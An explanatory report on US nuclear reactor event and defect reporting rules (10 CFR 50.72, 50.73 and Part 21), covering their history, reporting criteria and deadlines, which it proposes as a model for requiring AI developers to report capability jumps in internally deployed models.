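# US nuclear event and defect reporting rules as a model for timed reports of AI capability jumps

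## Nuclear reactors, their regulator and the three reporting rules

Companies that run nuclear power reactors in the United States must telephone the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the agency that licenses and inspects civilian reactors, when certain things go wrong. The deadline is one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. For many events they must also send a written report within 60 days. Firms that sell safety parts and services to reactors must report defects under separate deadlines. The rules took their basic form between 1977 and 1983, and the industry and the NRC have argued about them ever since. They are also a possible template for artificial intelligence (AI), where a company can make a model much more capable well before anyone outside the company sees it.

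The NRC's priorities for fiscal year 2026 combine protecting public health and safety with efficient and reliable licensing. The reporting rules reflect both aims. The agency wants to hear about problems early, and it has rewritten the rules several times because it was receiving too many reports of events that didn't matter.

### What a reactor must always be able to do

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in its core. Water carries the heat away, and steam turns a turbine. Control rods inserted into the core stop the chain reaction within seconds, which operators call a scram or a trip. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat for days and weeks, so the core still needs cooling after a successful shutdown and can melt without it.

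The telephone rule names four safety functions that must not fail. eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, the government's online copy of the regulation, lists them as shutting the reactor down and keeping it safely shut down, removing leftover ("residual") heat, controlling the release of radioactive material, and limiting the consequences of an accident. Much of a plant's equipment exists for these functions and does little or nothing on an ordinary day. Emergency cooling systems force water into the reactor if it loses its cooling water. Valves close off the pipes that run through the containment, the sealed structure around the reactor, and sprays and fans cool it. Diesel generators supply electricity when the normal supply fails.

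Engineers build a safety system as two or more "trains", each a complete set of equipment (pump, valves, controls, power supply) that can do the whole job alone. If a plant has two trains for emergency cooling and the pump in one breaks, the plant has lost half its emergency cooling equipment, but the other train can still cool the core. If the second train has been taken apart for maintenance when the pump breaks, neither train can cool the core.

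The telephone rule follows this logic closely. A licensee must call about a condition that could have prevented one of the four functions, but it need not call on that ground about the failure of an individual component if redundant equipment in the same system was working and available. The eCFR text also covers procedural errors and the discovery of a mistake in design, analysis, fabrication or construction. This matters because redundancy protects a plant much better against random failures than against a shared flaw. If both trains contain the same faulty relay, both may fail in an accident.

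### The licence and its technical specifications

A commercial power reactor in the United States needs an NRC licence to operate, and the company that holds the licence is called the licensee. The licence includes technical specifications, a set of operating limits written for that plant. They set safety limits that the plant must never exceed, and state which equipment must work and how long the plant may keep running while some of it is out of service. If the repair isn't done in that time, the operators typically have to shut the reactor down.

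The technical specifications always give a reactor operator a written standard to compare the plant with, and two triggers in the telephone rule depend directly on them. Operators must report starting a shutdown that the specifications require. They must also report deliberately departing from the specifications under section 50.54(x), which lets them break a licence condition in an emergency when necessary to protect the public. In both cases, the staff on shift can compare what they have just done with a document already in the control room. Other triggers, such as whether the plant is "seriously degraded", require much more judgement.

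### Three rules, three purposes

The regulations are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), and people in the industry refer to them by number.

**10 CFR 50.72** requires the licensee of an operating power reactor to report events by calling the NRC Operations Center over a dedicated telephone system. The call is known as an event notification. NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, a training text from 2013, explains that the NRC wants the call at once because it may need to act immediately to protect the public, or may need accurate information because the public is already worried. The officer who takes the call has to judge independently whether the reactor is safe and likely to stay so, so the NRC wants the caller to be someone who understands the event, and it records the conversation. While the event lasts, the licensee must also immediately report any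 worsening of conditions and any "information related to plant behavior that is not understood." If the licensee has declared one of the more serious classes of emergency, it must also switch on an automatic link that sends plant data to the Operations Center.

**10 CFR 50.73** requires the licensee to submit a written licensee event report (LER), which describes the event, its root causes and what the company has done to fix them. The purpose is to learn from events. According to the NRC manual, specialists at headquarters review the reports for significant weaknesses in design, operation or equipment, for trends, and for accident precursors, which are smaller events that could have led to a serious accident. The NRC can then send out inspectors or warn the rest of the industry, and it publishes the reports on its website. Some events require only a telephone call and others only an LER,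 because an event can be worth studying without needing an urgent response.

**10 CFR Part 21** requires suppliers, as well as reactor owners, to report defects. It covers "basic components", the parts on which a reactor's safety functions depend, and related services such as design, testing and consulting. The rule, NRC's *Reporting of Defects and Noncompliance*, applies to companies and also to individual directors and "responsible officers", which includes presidents, vice-presidents and anyone else with executive authority over the work. Any of them who receives information reasonably indicating a defect that could create a substantial safety hazard (roughly, a major loss of protection for the public) must notify the NRC, unless that person actually knows that the NRC has already been informed. A supplier may have sold the same part to a dozen plants, and no single plant is well placed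 to notice that. A licensee that evaluates a defect and reports it under 50.72 or 50.73 has also met its duty under Part 21, so the separate supplier process applies mostly to firms that have no reactor.

The table sets the three side by side.

| Rule | Who owes the report | Form | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.72 | Licensee | Telephone call, within hours | Quick response by the NRC and accurate news for the public |
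| 10 CFR 50.73 | Licensee | Written report, within 60 days | Finding causes, trends and precursors |
| 10 CFR Part 21 | Suppliers, builders and licensees, with their directors and responsible officers | Notice of a defect after an evaluation | Catching faults in parts and services that several plants may share |

### How the rules came about

The supplier's duty is the oldest of the three. Section 206 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, the law that created the NRC, required directors and responsible officers to report defects. The NRC set out the procedures in Part 21, published on 6 June 1977. By then, the vice-president of a valve company who learned of a bad valve had a specific rule to follow, but the telephone rule for the people operating the reactor did not yet exist.

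It came after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor lost cooling water on 28 March 1979 and part of its core melted. The company that ran the plant was slow to notify the authorities. The Energy Innovation Reform Project (2026), a policy research group, recounts that Congress and the NRC's leadership then directed the agency to put safety at existing reactors ahead of licensing new ones.

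Eleven months after the accident, on 29 February 1980, the NRC issued the first version of 50.72. It required licensees to report 12 types of significant event within an hour, including a plant in an uncontrolled condition, a breach of a safety limit and an uncontrolled release of radioactivity. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*, prepared for a much later revision, the original reasoning was that the government's ability to make timely decisions and give the public adequate assurances depends heavily on how fast licensees pass on what they know. In section 201 of the NRC's authorization act for fiscal year 1980, Congress also called for immediate notice of any accident that could release fission products (the radioactive remains of split atoms) beyond the limits for normal operation. The NRC responded by making immediate notification a condition of every operating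 licence.

By February 1983 the NRC's staff had drafted a replacement for the 1980 rule and its single deadline. Stello (1983), in *CRGR Meeting Number 32 Agenda Modification*, put the draft before an internal committee that reviewed new requirements. According to the draft, licensees had sometimes found the 1980 criteria vague, and the NRC had sometimes found the resulting calls of little value. One criterion, for example, covered any injury on site that sent a worker to an outside medical facility, and the NRC received a large number of reports about injured workers. In many cases the caller could not tell the NRC whether the call was due under 50.72, the technical specifications or some other requirement, or was just a courtesy.

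The NRC received twenty comment letters on an earlier proposal. Ten commenters objected to a trigger for any unplanned release that led to the evacuation of a building, partly because staff might hesitate to evacuate if doing so meant a call to the regulator. Any reporting rule can discourage the safe action in this way if its trigger is badly chosen. The NRC dropped the reference to evacuation and tied the criterion to measured rates of release instead. Other commenters warned that operators would take too long to work out whether their plant's procedures covered a given condition. The NRC thought operators ought to know their own procedures, but it did narrow the wording to events that significantly compromise safety.

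Several companies wanted scrams taken out of the one-hour group, and some called them "non-events". The NRC rejected that description, because information about scrams had helped it find safety problems, but it agreed that they were less urgent than other events and gave companies four hours to report them. It also raised the threshold for reporting radioactive releases from 25 per cent of the allowable limit to twice the limit, saying that the lower figure had produced reports of little use. The draft tightened the rule in other places by adding events that the 1980 version had missed, such as a major loss of the plant's ability to assess an emergency or communicate about it.

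The final version of 50.72 appeared on 29 August 1983. Its most lasting change was to separate emergencies from other events, which got their own list and longer deadlines. Emergencies follow a scale from the NRC's 1980 guidance, which runs from an unusual event through an alert and a site area emergency to a general emergency, where the core is melting or about to melt. The two lowest steps give early notice of minor events that could become major ones if an operator makes an error or more equipment fails. The same year the NRC created 50.73, a separate regulation for the LER, and the staff gave the two rules similar wording and thresholds. Amendments in 1992 and 2000 led to the present grouping of non-emergency events by deadlines of one, four and eight hours.

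Licensees were frustrated by the NRC's wider reforms after Three Mile Island, according to the Energy Innovation Reform Project. They thought the reforms put so much weight on prescriptive standards that they drew attention away from significant safety issues. In 2018 a petitioner asked the NRC to abolish telephone reports for non-emergency events, but the agency chose to shorten the list of events that require them. In September 2026 it included changes to both non-emergency event reporting and defect reporting in a broad proposal to overhaul its reactor regulations (Hale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*). Public comment runs for 30 days after the proposal is published in the Federal Register, so the rules described here are in force but may soon change.

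### The question for AI

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, usually use a model internally before releasing it to the public. Staff may spend weeks or months using it to write code, run experiments or help build the next model. Some models are never released. Internal deployment means this use of a model inside the company, before or without public release.

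The model may become more capable during that time through more training, better tools or better instructions, so the company's last public report may describe a much weaker model. A capability jump is a gain in an internal model's abilities that is large or sudden enough to change the risk assessment. Suppose a company judged a model safe to connect to its internal network because the model was poor at breaking into computers, and further training then made it good at that. The judgement that justified the connection no longer holds, even though nothing has broken and nobody has been hurt.

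Some people want developers to report gains like this to a government body by a fixed deadline, much as a licensee telephones the NRC. The shift manager at a reactor can check an event against technical specifications, four named safety functions and decades of NRC guidance. A frontier developer has no comparable operating licence, so before such a rule could be written, someone would have to decide how large a gain must be reported and which day counts as the day the company found it.

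## Which reactor events must be reported

The NRC sets specific tests for which events must be reported, such as whether the reactor tripped, whether the licence required a shutdown, or whether the company is planning a news release. Shift crews therefore seldom have to decide whether an event was "significant" in general. The tests for telephone reports are in section 50.72 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and those for written reports are in section 50.73, *Licensee event report system*.

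NRC staff explain how to apply both rules in *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (NUREG-1022, Revision 3), published in 2013. Much of it is worked examples. It has no legal force of its own, but it describes what the staff will accept. The NRC revised it because ambiguities in the previous edition had made several reporting questions slow to resolve. Where a reporting criterion calls for engineering judgment, the NRC accepts either a documented analysis or the judgment of a technically qualified person, depending on how complex and serious the matter is. It suggests but does not require that the company record who made the judgment, when and on what basis.

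Most of the criteria fall into seven groups.

| What triggers the report | Telephone call (50.72) | Written report (50.73) |
|---|---|---|
| The company declares an emergency | Yes | Only if the event meets another criterion |
| The plant reaches a limit in its licence | Start of a required shutdown; emergency departure from the specifications | Completion of a required shutdown; emergency departure; any prohibited condition |
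| A safety system starts | Any unplanned trip of a running reactor; other listed systems if the demand was real | The same, plus many false starts |
| A safety function could have failed | If that was still true at discovery | If it was true at any time in the previous three years |
| One cause disables several trains | No separate criterion | Yes |
| The plant is seriously degraded or in a dangerous unanalyzed condition | Yes | Yes |
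| The company plans a news release or tells another agency | Yes | No |

### Declared emergencies

Each plant's NRC-approved emergency plan specifies four emergency classes, and the company must call the NRC once it declares an emergency in any of them. The crew therefore needs almost no judgment to decide whether to report, though it may need a good deal to decide whether to declare. Sometimes a company realizes afterwards that conditions had met the plan's criteria but nobody had declared an emergency. Some companies have then declared one and ended it at once, but the NRC accepts a prompt call instead.

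The rule on written reports has no criterion for emergency declarations. It has criteria for natural events and other outside conditions that posed an "actual threat" to the plant or significantly hampered its staff, and for internal hazards such as fires and toxic gas. At a plant in southern California, an earthquake set off alarms in one control room, although instruments measured an acceleration of less than 0.02 g. The licensee declared an unusual event, called the NRC within 30 minutes, inspected the plant and ended the event. It sent no LER, because the earthquake had posed no actual threat. A plant in southern Florida had to call the NRC and send an LER when a hurricane brought winds above 140 miles per hour, cut off its outside power and damaged its fire-fighting water supply.

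Precautions alone don't count as evidence of a threat, so putting out sandbags doesn't by itself require a report. To judge whether an event hampers staff, the NRC suggests asking whether the plant could seal off the affected room for a substantial period and still run safely.

Licensees must also phone the NRC about a major loss of the means to handle an emergency, such as warning sirens or communications. The NRC has declined to set a numerical threshold for sirens because losing 10 per cent of them in a densely populated area may matter more than losing half in a sparsely populated one. Each licensee sets its own threshold, so the same percentage loss could require a call from one plant but not another.

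### Limits in the licence

In one of the NRC's cases, a battery charger failed and the technical specifications gave the operators two hours to repair it or begin shutting down. They missed the deadline, started to reduce power and called the NRC, as the telephone rule requires when a required shutdown starts. Then they fixed the charger and stopped the shutdown with the reactor still at 96 per cent power. The licensee did not have to file an LER under this criterion, which applies only when a required shutdown is completed.

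Whether this criterion covers an early shutdown can depend on the company's own estimate of how long a repair will take. Another plant lost one of its two outside power supplies and had 72 hours to restore it. Its staff expected the repair to take longer, so they shut down soon after finding the problem. The NRC treats that as a required shutdown. If the staff could have finished the repair in time but chose to shut down anyway, perhaps to do other work as well, the criterion would not apply.

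An LER is also due for any condition that the specifications prohibit, which often means equipment out of service for too long. The NRC's limit is the time allowed for repair plus the time allowed for shutdown. For example, an accumulator (a tank of emergency cooling water) may have the wrong boron concentration for 72 hours, and operators then have six more hours to shut the reactor down. The condition is reportable after 78 hours, even if nobody knew about it until later and staff corrected it as soon as they found it.

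Often nobody knows when a piece of equipment failed, because a standby pump, for example, may sit idle for a month between tests. The NRC has plant staff assume that a fault found in an on-time test arose when they found it, unless firm evidence shows that it is older. If the test was late, they assume that the fault dates from the day the test was due. This keeps routine test failures out of the reporting system, but it also means that a pump could be useless for three weeks without anyone having to report it.

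Sometimes firm evidence shows that a component was out of service before the test that revealed the problem. One component failed its 30-day test, and a review found that a maintenance crew had assembled it incorrectly 30 days earlier. The specifications allowed it to be out of service for only seven days plus eight hours, so the licensee had to file an LER. Slow laboratory results can also make an event reportable. In one of the NRC's examples, a licensee sends an air filter sample to a laboratory, keeps running the plant, and learns on the twentieth day that the filter has failed. By then the filter has been out of service for at least 20 days, which exceeds the limit of seven days and six hours.

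There are exceptions for breaches of purely administrative requirements, for late tests that the equipment then passes, and for specifications that the NRC has relaxed since the event. A radioactive release to the air is also reportable if its average concentration over one hour exceeds 20 times the NRC's limit for areas open to the public.

Tests like these leave little to argue about, but they depend on someone having foreseen the problem and written a limit for it.

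### Safety systems that start

Safety systems are usually idle, so a crew can easily tell when one starts. The NRC wants to know when this happens because the systems should work when needed and because plants shouldn't activate them often or unnecessarily.

eCFR's text of the telephone rule covers any trip of a reactor that is "critical", meaning that its chain reaction is sustaining itself, unless the trip was part of a planned sequence. It also covers real demands for emergency core cooling, including demands that "should have resulted" in water reaching the reactor. If conditions call for emergency cooling and an operator has locked all the pumps off, no water flows, but the company still has to call. A longer list of equipment, including containment isolation valves and emergency diesel generators, is reportable if it starts on a "valid" signal or because an operator started it in response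 to a problem.

A valid signal is one that reflects actual conditions in the plant. If a safety system starts on a false signal, the licensee's duty depends on which system started and what state it was in:

- If the false signal trips a critical reactor, the licensee must call and must also write an LER.
- If it starts another listed system, no urgent call is due. The licensee sends an LER or, if it prefers, makes a telephone report within the same 60 days.
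- If staff had already taken the system properly out of service, or if it had already done its job, nothing is due. One example is a false trip signal at a reactor with no fuel in it and its control rod drives out of service.

If a false start also shows that the system would not have worked in a real accident, the licensee has to consider the other reporting criteria.

A signal caused by human error can still be valid. A technician once caused a short circuit that cut power to an essential electrical circuit, and a diesel generator started. The signal to start the generator was valid because the circuit really had lost power.

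The exception for planned starts has also caused disagreement. At one boiling water reactor, both pumps that recirculate water through the core stopped. A written procedure required the operators to trip the reactor in that situation, and they did. The licensee called the NRC but later withdrew the report, reasoning that the operators had only followed a procedure. NRC staff disagreed, because the pump failure had made the trip necessary and nobody had planned it. The exception also doesn't cover a start that was only known to be likely. At another plant, a maintenance crew had a written warning that its work might set off several safety systems, and it did. The signals were false, so no call was due, but the licensee still had to file an LER because nobody had definitely expected the systems to start.

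These criteria take little judgment to apply and catch many events that did no harm. But they can miss a broken safety system for months if nobody needs it during that time.

### Safety functions that could have failed

To cover broken equipment that nobody has called on, both rules include any condition that "could have prevented" one of the four safety functions. Taken literally, that might include almost any fault. The NRC reads it as a reasonable expectation that the function would have failed, and in practice this comes down to three questions:

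1. Was the equipment inoperable, meaning that staff could not rely on it to do its job, at a time when the specifications required it?
2. Did this result from an error, a failure or a deficiency, and not from planned maintenance within the specifications?
3. Was there no working redundant equipment in the same system?

If all three answers are yes, the licensee reports. Equipment in poor condition that still counts as operable is not reportable under this criterion.

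If one of two redundant pumps fails for a reason that doesn't affect the other, the exception for redundant equipment applies and the licensee doesn't have to report the failure under this criterion. The licensee may still have to file an LER later if the repair takes too long.

If two pieces of equipment in a system back each other up and both fail, the licensee must report it. During one refuelling, a plant had one of its two emergency diesel generators disassembled for maintenance when the other failed a test. The licensee had to call the NRC and write a licensee event report (LER). Working offsite power would not have changed this, because the redundancy exception covers only equipment in the same system.

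Some safety systems have a single train, such as high-pressure coolant injection, which many boiling water reactors use to force water into the core. Staff at one plant found a faulty flow controller while preparing to test this system. The specifications allowed them seven days to fix it as long as other cooling systems worked, but the licensee still had to report it and called within 28 minutes. A faulty part can therefore be reportable in a single-train system even if it would not be in a system with two trains.

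The harder cases involve one pump that has failed and another that might have. Suppose a standby pump seizes in a test, and staff find the wrong lubricant in it and in a second pump. The event is reportable because staff can reasonably expect that the second pump would also have failed if it had been run. If only the first pump had the wrong lubricant, the licensee has to work out whether staff would have put it in the second as well. The event is not reportable if the procedure required a test of the first pump before work began on the second, and that test clearly exposed the mistake. The licensee must report the event if the procedure itself specified the wrong lubricant and the problem came to light only when the first pump failed in use.

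In 1985 the NRC warned the industry about a reactor where a control rod had stuck during a test. Further tests found three more rods that wouldn't go in and 11 that hesitated before going in. The licensee wrongly treated each one as a separate random failure and concluded that none was reportable. In fact, oil in the compressed air system was making the valves that release the rods fail. The NRC's position is that a single stuck rod may cast no doubt on the others, but several stuck rods do, even if nobody yet knows why they stuck.

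The NRC doesn't require licensees to search for hidden faults of this kind, but they must report any they find during routine work, such as analysing earlier events. A licensee that investigates less will probably find less to report.

### One cause behind several failures

The written rule has two more criteria for shared faults. The simpler one applies when a single cause has made two independent trains of one safety system inoperable, or at least one train in each of several systems. At one plant, staff found that an emergency service water pump was delivering too little water, and three days later they found the same problem in a second pump. Barnacles and other marine growth had built up on both. The licensee had to send an LER even though staff found the failures on different days, and would have had to even if a third pump had been working.

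The other criterion applies when a single cause "could have prevented" trains in different systems from performing their functions. In one case, staff found a valve stem with a crack 75 per cent of the way through. The stem was made of an unsuitable material installed years earlier, and a similar valve in another system contained the same material. This was reportable if the second valve could reasonably have been expected to fail too, which might depend on whether routine maintenance would have caught the damage in time. The rule exempts normal wear and any shared dependency that is an expected part of the approved design. For example, a plant need not report that two heat exchangers in different systems need cleaning on the usual schedule.

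Both criteria require staff to recognise a common cause. If they don't, they may record two unrelated failures and report neither.

### "Seriously degraded" and "unanalyzed"

The criteria that require the most judgment apply when the plant's condition, including its main safety barriers, is "seriously degraded", or when the plant is in an "unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". The barriers are the metal cladding around the fuel, the pipes and vessel that hold the reactor's cooling water, and the containment.

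For a crack in one of these barriers, the NRC uses an American Society of Mechanical Engineers code that sets limits on flaws in reactor equipment. Under the 2013 guidance, a flaw in the cooling system was reportable if the company could not find it acceptable under the code, either by comparing it with a table or by analysing the individual flaw. At one plant, a two-piece metal ring held a flange to the reactor vessel, and staff had to report that about half of one piece had corroded away. For steam generators, whose tubes carry the reactor's hot water, the test comes from the plant's own specifications. A worn tube that is due for repair is not a serious problem in itself if the tubes still meet the plant's limits for strength and leakage.

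Fuel cladding has no such table, and a company must report cladding failures if they exceed what it expected. One company estimated that six to 12 fuel rods had failed. Inspectors found holes in about 300 rods, spread over 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies.

"Unanalyzed" is harder to apply. When the NRC wrote the rules in 1983, its commissioners acknowledged that two unrelated parts out of service at the same time would "technically" be an unanalyzed condition. They wanted reports only if the parts were functionally related or the combination significantly compromised safety. Missing fire barriers between two redundant shutdown trains are reportable, since one fire could destroy both. If only one train lacks protection and the other is properly protected in a different area, the condition is not reportable. For cases in between, the 2013 guidance repeated a 1983 policy that a licensee in doubt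 should report.

These explanations did not settle the matter. After the industry's 2018 petition, the NRC reviewed the notifications that companies had submitted and withdrawn, and it met with the industry in August 2023 to discuss this part of the guidance. It published a draft replacement, Supplement 2 to NUREG-1022, for comment in April 2024. It issued the final version that September, 41 years after the two phrases entered the rules.

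The clearest change is in an example about suspected fuel damage. Tests at a plant had found four confirmed fuel leaks and 12 possible ones, and the licensee called the NRC because it thought the damage was widespread. Further tests traced the suspicious readings to radioactive material trapped in deposits on the fuel, and the licensee withdrew its report. In 2013 the NRC used this as an example of a proper retraction. Under the NRC's 2024 version, with the same facts, no call would be due until further analysis had shown whether the fuel was seriously degraded. The change comes from a new definition of "discovery", which also determines when the time limit for reporting starts.

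Other changes seem to loosen the guidance in some places and tighten it in others. The NRC left out the advice to report when in doubt, although the commissioners' 1983 statement of it remains on record. In 2013, discovering that a system didn't meet the single-failure criterion, the requirement that it survive the failure of any one part, was enough to require a report, but the 2024 example is a system that "would have failed to meet its safety function". The wording on cracks seems stricter, because it mentions the code's acceptance tables and no longer mentions the separate analysis that could excuse a flaw.

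The NRC's draft and the final text differ only slightly. The final text adds, for example, that plants need not report a part's failure if it results from wear that their maintenance programme treats as acceptable. Some passages in both versions describe plants as "severely" degraded, although the regulation's word is "seriously".

### Public attention and the catch-all rule

A licensee must also call the NRC about an event related to health, safety or the environment if it plans a news release or informs another government agency. The NRC requires this because reporters will soon call it for an explanation. The duty begins when someone with the authority to approve the plan to tell the press or the agency does so, or when the licensee tells them, whichever comes first.

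This trigger depends on public concern, which may have little to do with danger. Applying it takes little judgment about the reactor, and it covers events that have nothing to do with one. Licensees have had to call about a man who drowned while fishing in a discharge canal, an endangered sea turtle in a water intake, and emergency sirens that went off by mistake. The NRC has tried to exclude the most trivial cases, such as a broken aircraft warning light on a chimney or five gallons of diesel spilled on gravel. A routine radioactive release is not reportable on this ground, but it becomes reportable if it attracts media attention.

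Any list of reportable events will miss something, so a separate regulation, 50.9(b), requires a licensee to notify the NRC of information it has identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety, if no other rule already covers it. A licensee could try to avoid this duty by never identifying anything as significant, but the NRC stated in 1987 that a licensee "cannot evade the rule by never 'finding' information to be significant". The steps a licensee took to evaluate the information can show that it considered the matter important. The NRC also encourages voluntary reports.

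### What the written report must contain

An LER starts with a short abstract, followed by a narrative. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the narrative to be clear to readers who know nuclear plants in general but don't know this one. It must include the state of the plant before the event, any equipment already out of service that contributed, and when things happened. For each failure, the licensee must explain how staff discovered the problem and, if known, its cause and mechanism. The licensee must also name the manufacturer and model of each failed component, which lets the NRC look for the same part at other plants. If human performance was a root cause, the licensee must discuss the circumstances.

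The NRC advises companies to write licensee event reports (LERs) from the operator's point of view, including what the operator misunderstood. An LER should also include failures that would not have been reportable alone. An LER about a reactor trip, for example, should mention a pump that broke just afterward. When staff find an old design flaw, the company should estimate when the flaw was introduced and how long the faulty part was in service.

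The report must then assess the safety consequences, including what other equipment could have done the same job as the equipment that failed, so a reader can tell how much protection the plant had left. The NRC tells licensees not to write that an event had no significance for public health and safety without explaining why. Licensees must also describe what they will do to make a repeat less likely, and mention similar past events, but only those they know of at the same plant.

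The licensee must name someone who can answer questions. If it hasn't found the cause when the report is due, it sends what it has and describes the remaining investigation. It should revise the report later if the results would significantly change a reader's view of what happened or lead to substantially different repairs or precautions.

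## Reporting deadlines and when the clock starts

The NRC gives licensees between one hour and 60 days to report an event, depending on how soon the agency might need to act. The clock usually starts when the event happens for telephone calls, and when someone discovers it for written reports. If a fault stays hidden for weeks, the starting point can determine whether the licensee is late or doesn't have to call at all.

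### The four deadlines

The present deadlines date from October 2000. In *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000), the NRC matched each telephone deadline to an action it might have to take.

| Deadline | Main events | Time starts at | What the NRC may need to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | Declared emergency; emergency departure from the technical specifications under 50.54(x) | The declaration or the departure | Act immediately to protect the public |
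| Four hours | Start of a required shutdown; real demand for emergency core cooling; trip of a critical reactor; news release or notice to another agency | Occurrence | Act fairly promptly, for example by partly activating its response plan, or answer public concern |
| Eight hours | Seriously degraded plant; dangerous unanalyzed condition; other safety systems starting on a real demand; safety function that could have failed; contaminated person taken to an outside medical facility; major loss of emergency capability | Occurrence | Act within about a day, for example by starting a special inspection |
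| 60 days | Events that require an LER | Discovery | Study causes, trends and accident precursors |

After declaring an emergency, the company notifies state or local authorities first and then calls the NRC immediately, within one hour of the declaration at most. For an alert or anything worse, it also has an hour to switch on the automatic data link. If an event fits more than one of the telephone deadlines, the shortest one applies. Any licensee event report (LER) is still due separately. Callers in 1983 often couldn't say which rule applied, but the current text in the eCFR requires them to identify the emergency class or the paragraph of the rule.

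The telephone deadlines are outer limits, because the licensee must call "as soon as practical and in all cases" within the stated time. NRC's *Event Report Guidelines* allows some flexibility so that the call doesn't interfere with running the plant, but advises against automatically waiting until the time has nearly run out. A licensee must still call the Operations Center or send the licensee event report (LER) even if its staff have already discussed the event with the resident inspector (the NRC employee stationed at the plant) or an NRC inspector found the problem. Some plant staff have wrongly believed that discussing an event with the resident inspector was enough.

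The catch-all duty in 50.9(b) has its own limit of two working days, and the licensee notifies the head of the NRC's regional office.

In 2000 the NRC announced that it planned to treat a failure to make a required call, or a late four-hour or eight-hour call, as a Severity Level III violation if it substantially affected the agency's response. Failure to send a required licensee event report would be a less serious Level IV violation. Some commenters thought Level III was too harsh because most non-emergency calls contain information of low safety significance. The NRC replied that Level III would be appropriate in some cases but not in others.

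### Why the NRC allowed more time in 2000

Before the NRC changed its deadlines, licensees had one or four hours to report non-emergency events by phone and 30 days to write a licensee event report (LER). In July 1999 the NRC first proposed a simpler system, which would keep the one-hour deadline for declared emergencies and emergency departures from the technical specifications and allow eight hours for every other call. Most of the 27 comment letters came from companies that ran reactors, and most comments on the deadlines supported the proposal because it was simple.

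North Carolina objected and wanted to keep the four-hour limit for certain radioactive releases, for contaminated people taken to outside medical facilities, and for events that involved a news release or another agency. Its radiation protection division gives independent advice to state officials during an emergency, so late information could delay decisions about public health or public announcements. The state could ask the licensee directly, but it said this is difficult during an incident unless NRC rules require a prompt report.

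The NRC added a group of events that must be reported within four hours, but this met only part of the state's request. The deadline for reporting news releases stayed at four hours, while the deadline for reporting the transport of a contaminated person moved to eight. The NRC also removed the separate requirement to report radioactive releases by telephone, reasoning that a release large enough to need a prompt call would also lead to an emergency declaration.

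The other changes followed the same test of when the NRC might act:

- Real demands for emergency core cooling and the start of a required shutdown moved from one hour to four. The NRC might want to follow these events while they were still happening.
- Serious degradation had been due within one hour if staff found it while the reactor was running, and within four if they found it during a shutdown. Both became eight-hour reports.
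- Most other starts of safety systems moved from four hours to eight, and the NRC stopped requiring urgent calls about most false starts.

The deadline for reporting trips of a critical reactor stayed at four hours. Most commenters wanted the NRC to stop requiring calls about trips that happened when the reactor wasn't critical, but the NRC kept the requirement for trips on a valid signal because it wanted to look at those events the same day.

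One commenter suggested requiring eight-hour calls only for events that would make the NRC activate its emergency response organization. The agency rejected this because it sometimes activates that organization for events that seem minor when the licensee reports them. This is a good reason to set deadlines by type of event rather than by the caller's estimate of its severity. It also means that the deadlines only approximately match NRC action.

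The main argument for extending the LER deadline from 30 to 60 days was that reports would be more complete and accurate. Finding a root cause can take more than 30 days, so some licensees had to send a report and then amend it. Commenters expected the extra month to let engineers finish their evaluations first. The NRC agreed that there would be fewer amendments, but it warned licensees not to delay repairs or other corrective action.

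After the 2018 petition, NRC staff again considered a longer reporting period as one of several options, but they proposed removing six of the reporting requirements instead.

### Occurrence and discovery

When a reactor trips, control room operators know immediately, so occurrence and discovery coincide. A broken standby pump, however, may go unnoticed for weeks. If the eight-hour clock started when the pump broke, the licensee would miss the deadline before anyone knew about the failure.

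One commenter raised this in the 2000 rulemaking and asked the NRC to write "occurrence or discovery" into the eight-hour rule. The NRC refused, saying its guidance already covered the few cases involved. The regulation therefore still counts from "occurrence", and licensees have to rely on guidance with no legal force to determine when the clock starts for a hidden fault.

The guidance distinguishes events that have ended from conditions that still exist. If the event is over when staff discover it, the licensee may use the discovery rule for licensee event reports (LERs) to determine when the time limit for a call starts. If the condition still exists but nobody had recognised it, the licensee may need to evaluate it before deciding whether it is reportable. If nobody declared an emergency at the time and the plant is no longer in that condition, a call within one hour of discovering the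 mistake is enough.

The rule itself starts the LER clock at discovery. The Code of Federal Regulations requires the report to give the dates and approximate times of what happened and to explain how staff discovered each failure. If a train of a safety system was out of service, the licensee must also estimate the time from discovery until the train returned to service. The NRC can then see how long a fault went undetected and how long the company took to fix it.

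### How long an evaluation may delay a call

The NRC generally treats an event as discovered when someone at the plant first sees it, even if that person lacks the authority to decide whether it is reportable. In its example, a technician sees a problem that an engineer or supervisor can't review until later, and the 60-day reporting period starts on the day the technician saw it. Otherwise a company could extend its deadline by taking longer over the review.

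This works well for a leaking valve but is harder to apply when an engineer checks an old calculation and finds a number that may be wrong. Nobody has seen any equipment fail, and it may take days to find out whether the error matters. The NRC doesn't exempt problems found in design reviews, but it accepts that some need an evaluation first.

For these cases, the 2013 guidance refers to a 2008 NRC document about deciding whether equipment is operable. The more the issue matters for safety, the faster the evaluation should go. The licensee must take appropriate action, including reporting, once it no longer reasonably expects the equipment to work or significant doubts begin to arise, without waiting for proof that the equipment would have failed. But the NRC sets no maximum number of hours, and the licensee's own engineers are usually the first to judge how serious the issue is and when their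 doubts have become significant.

The new definition of "discovery" in the NRC's 2024 supplement can allow more time to report under the "seriously degraded" and "unanalyzed" criteria, for example when suspected fuel damage needs further analysis.

### A failure at 02:00, found at 09:00 and judged at 15:00

Suppose a boiling water reactor is running at full power on 1 March. At 02:00 a controller fails in its high-pressure coolant injection system, which has only one train. No alarm sounds. At 09:00 a technician finds the failed controller, and at 15:00 an engineer concludes that the system could not have done its job. The technical specifications required the system to be operable, so the plant must report within eight hours that a safety function could have failed.

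| If the eight hours start when | The call is due by |
|---|---|
| The controller fails, at 02:00 | 10:00 |
| The technician finds it, at 09:00 | 17:00 |
| The engineer reaches a conclusion, at 15:00 | 23:00 |

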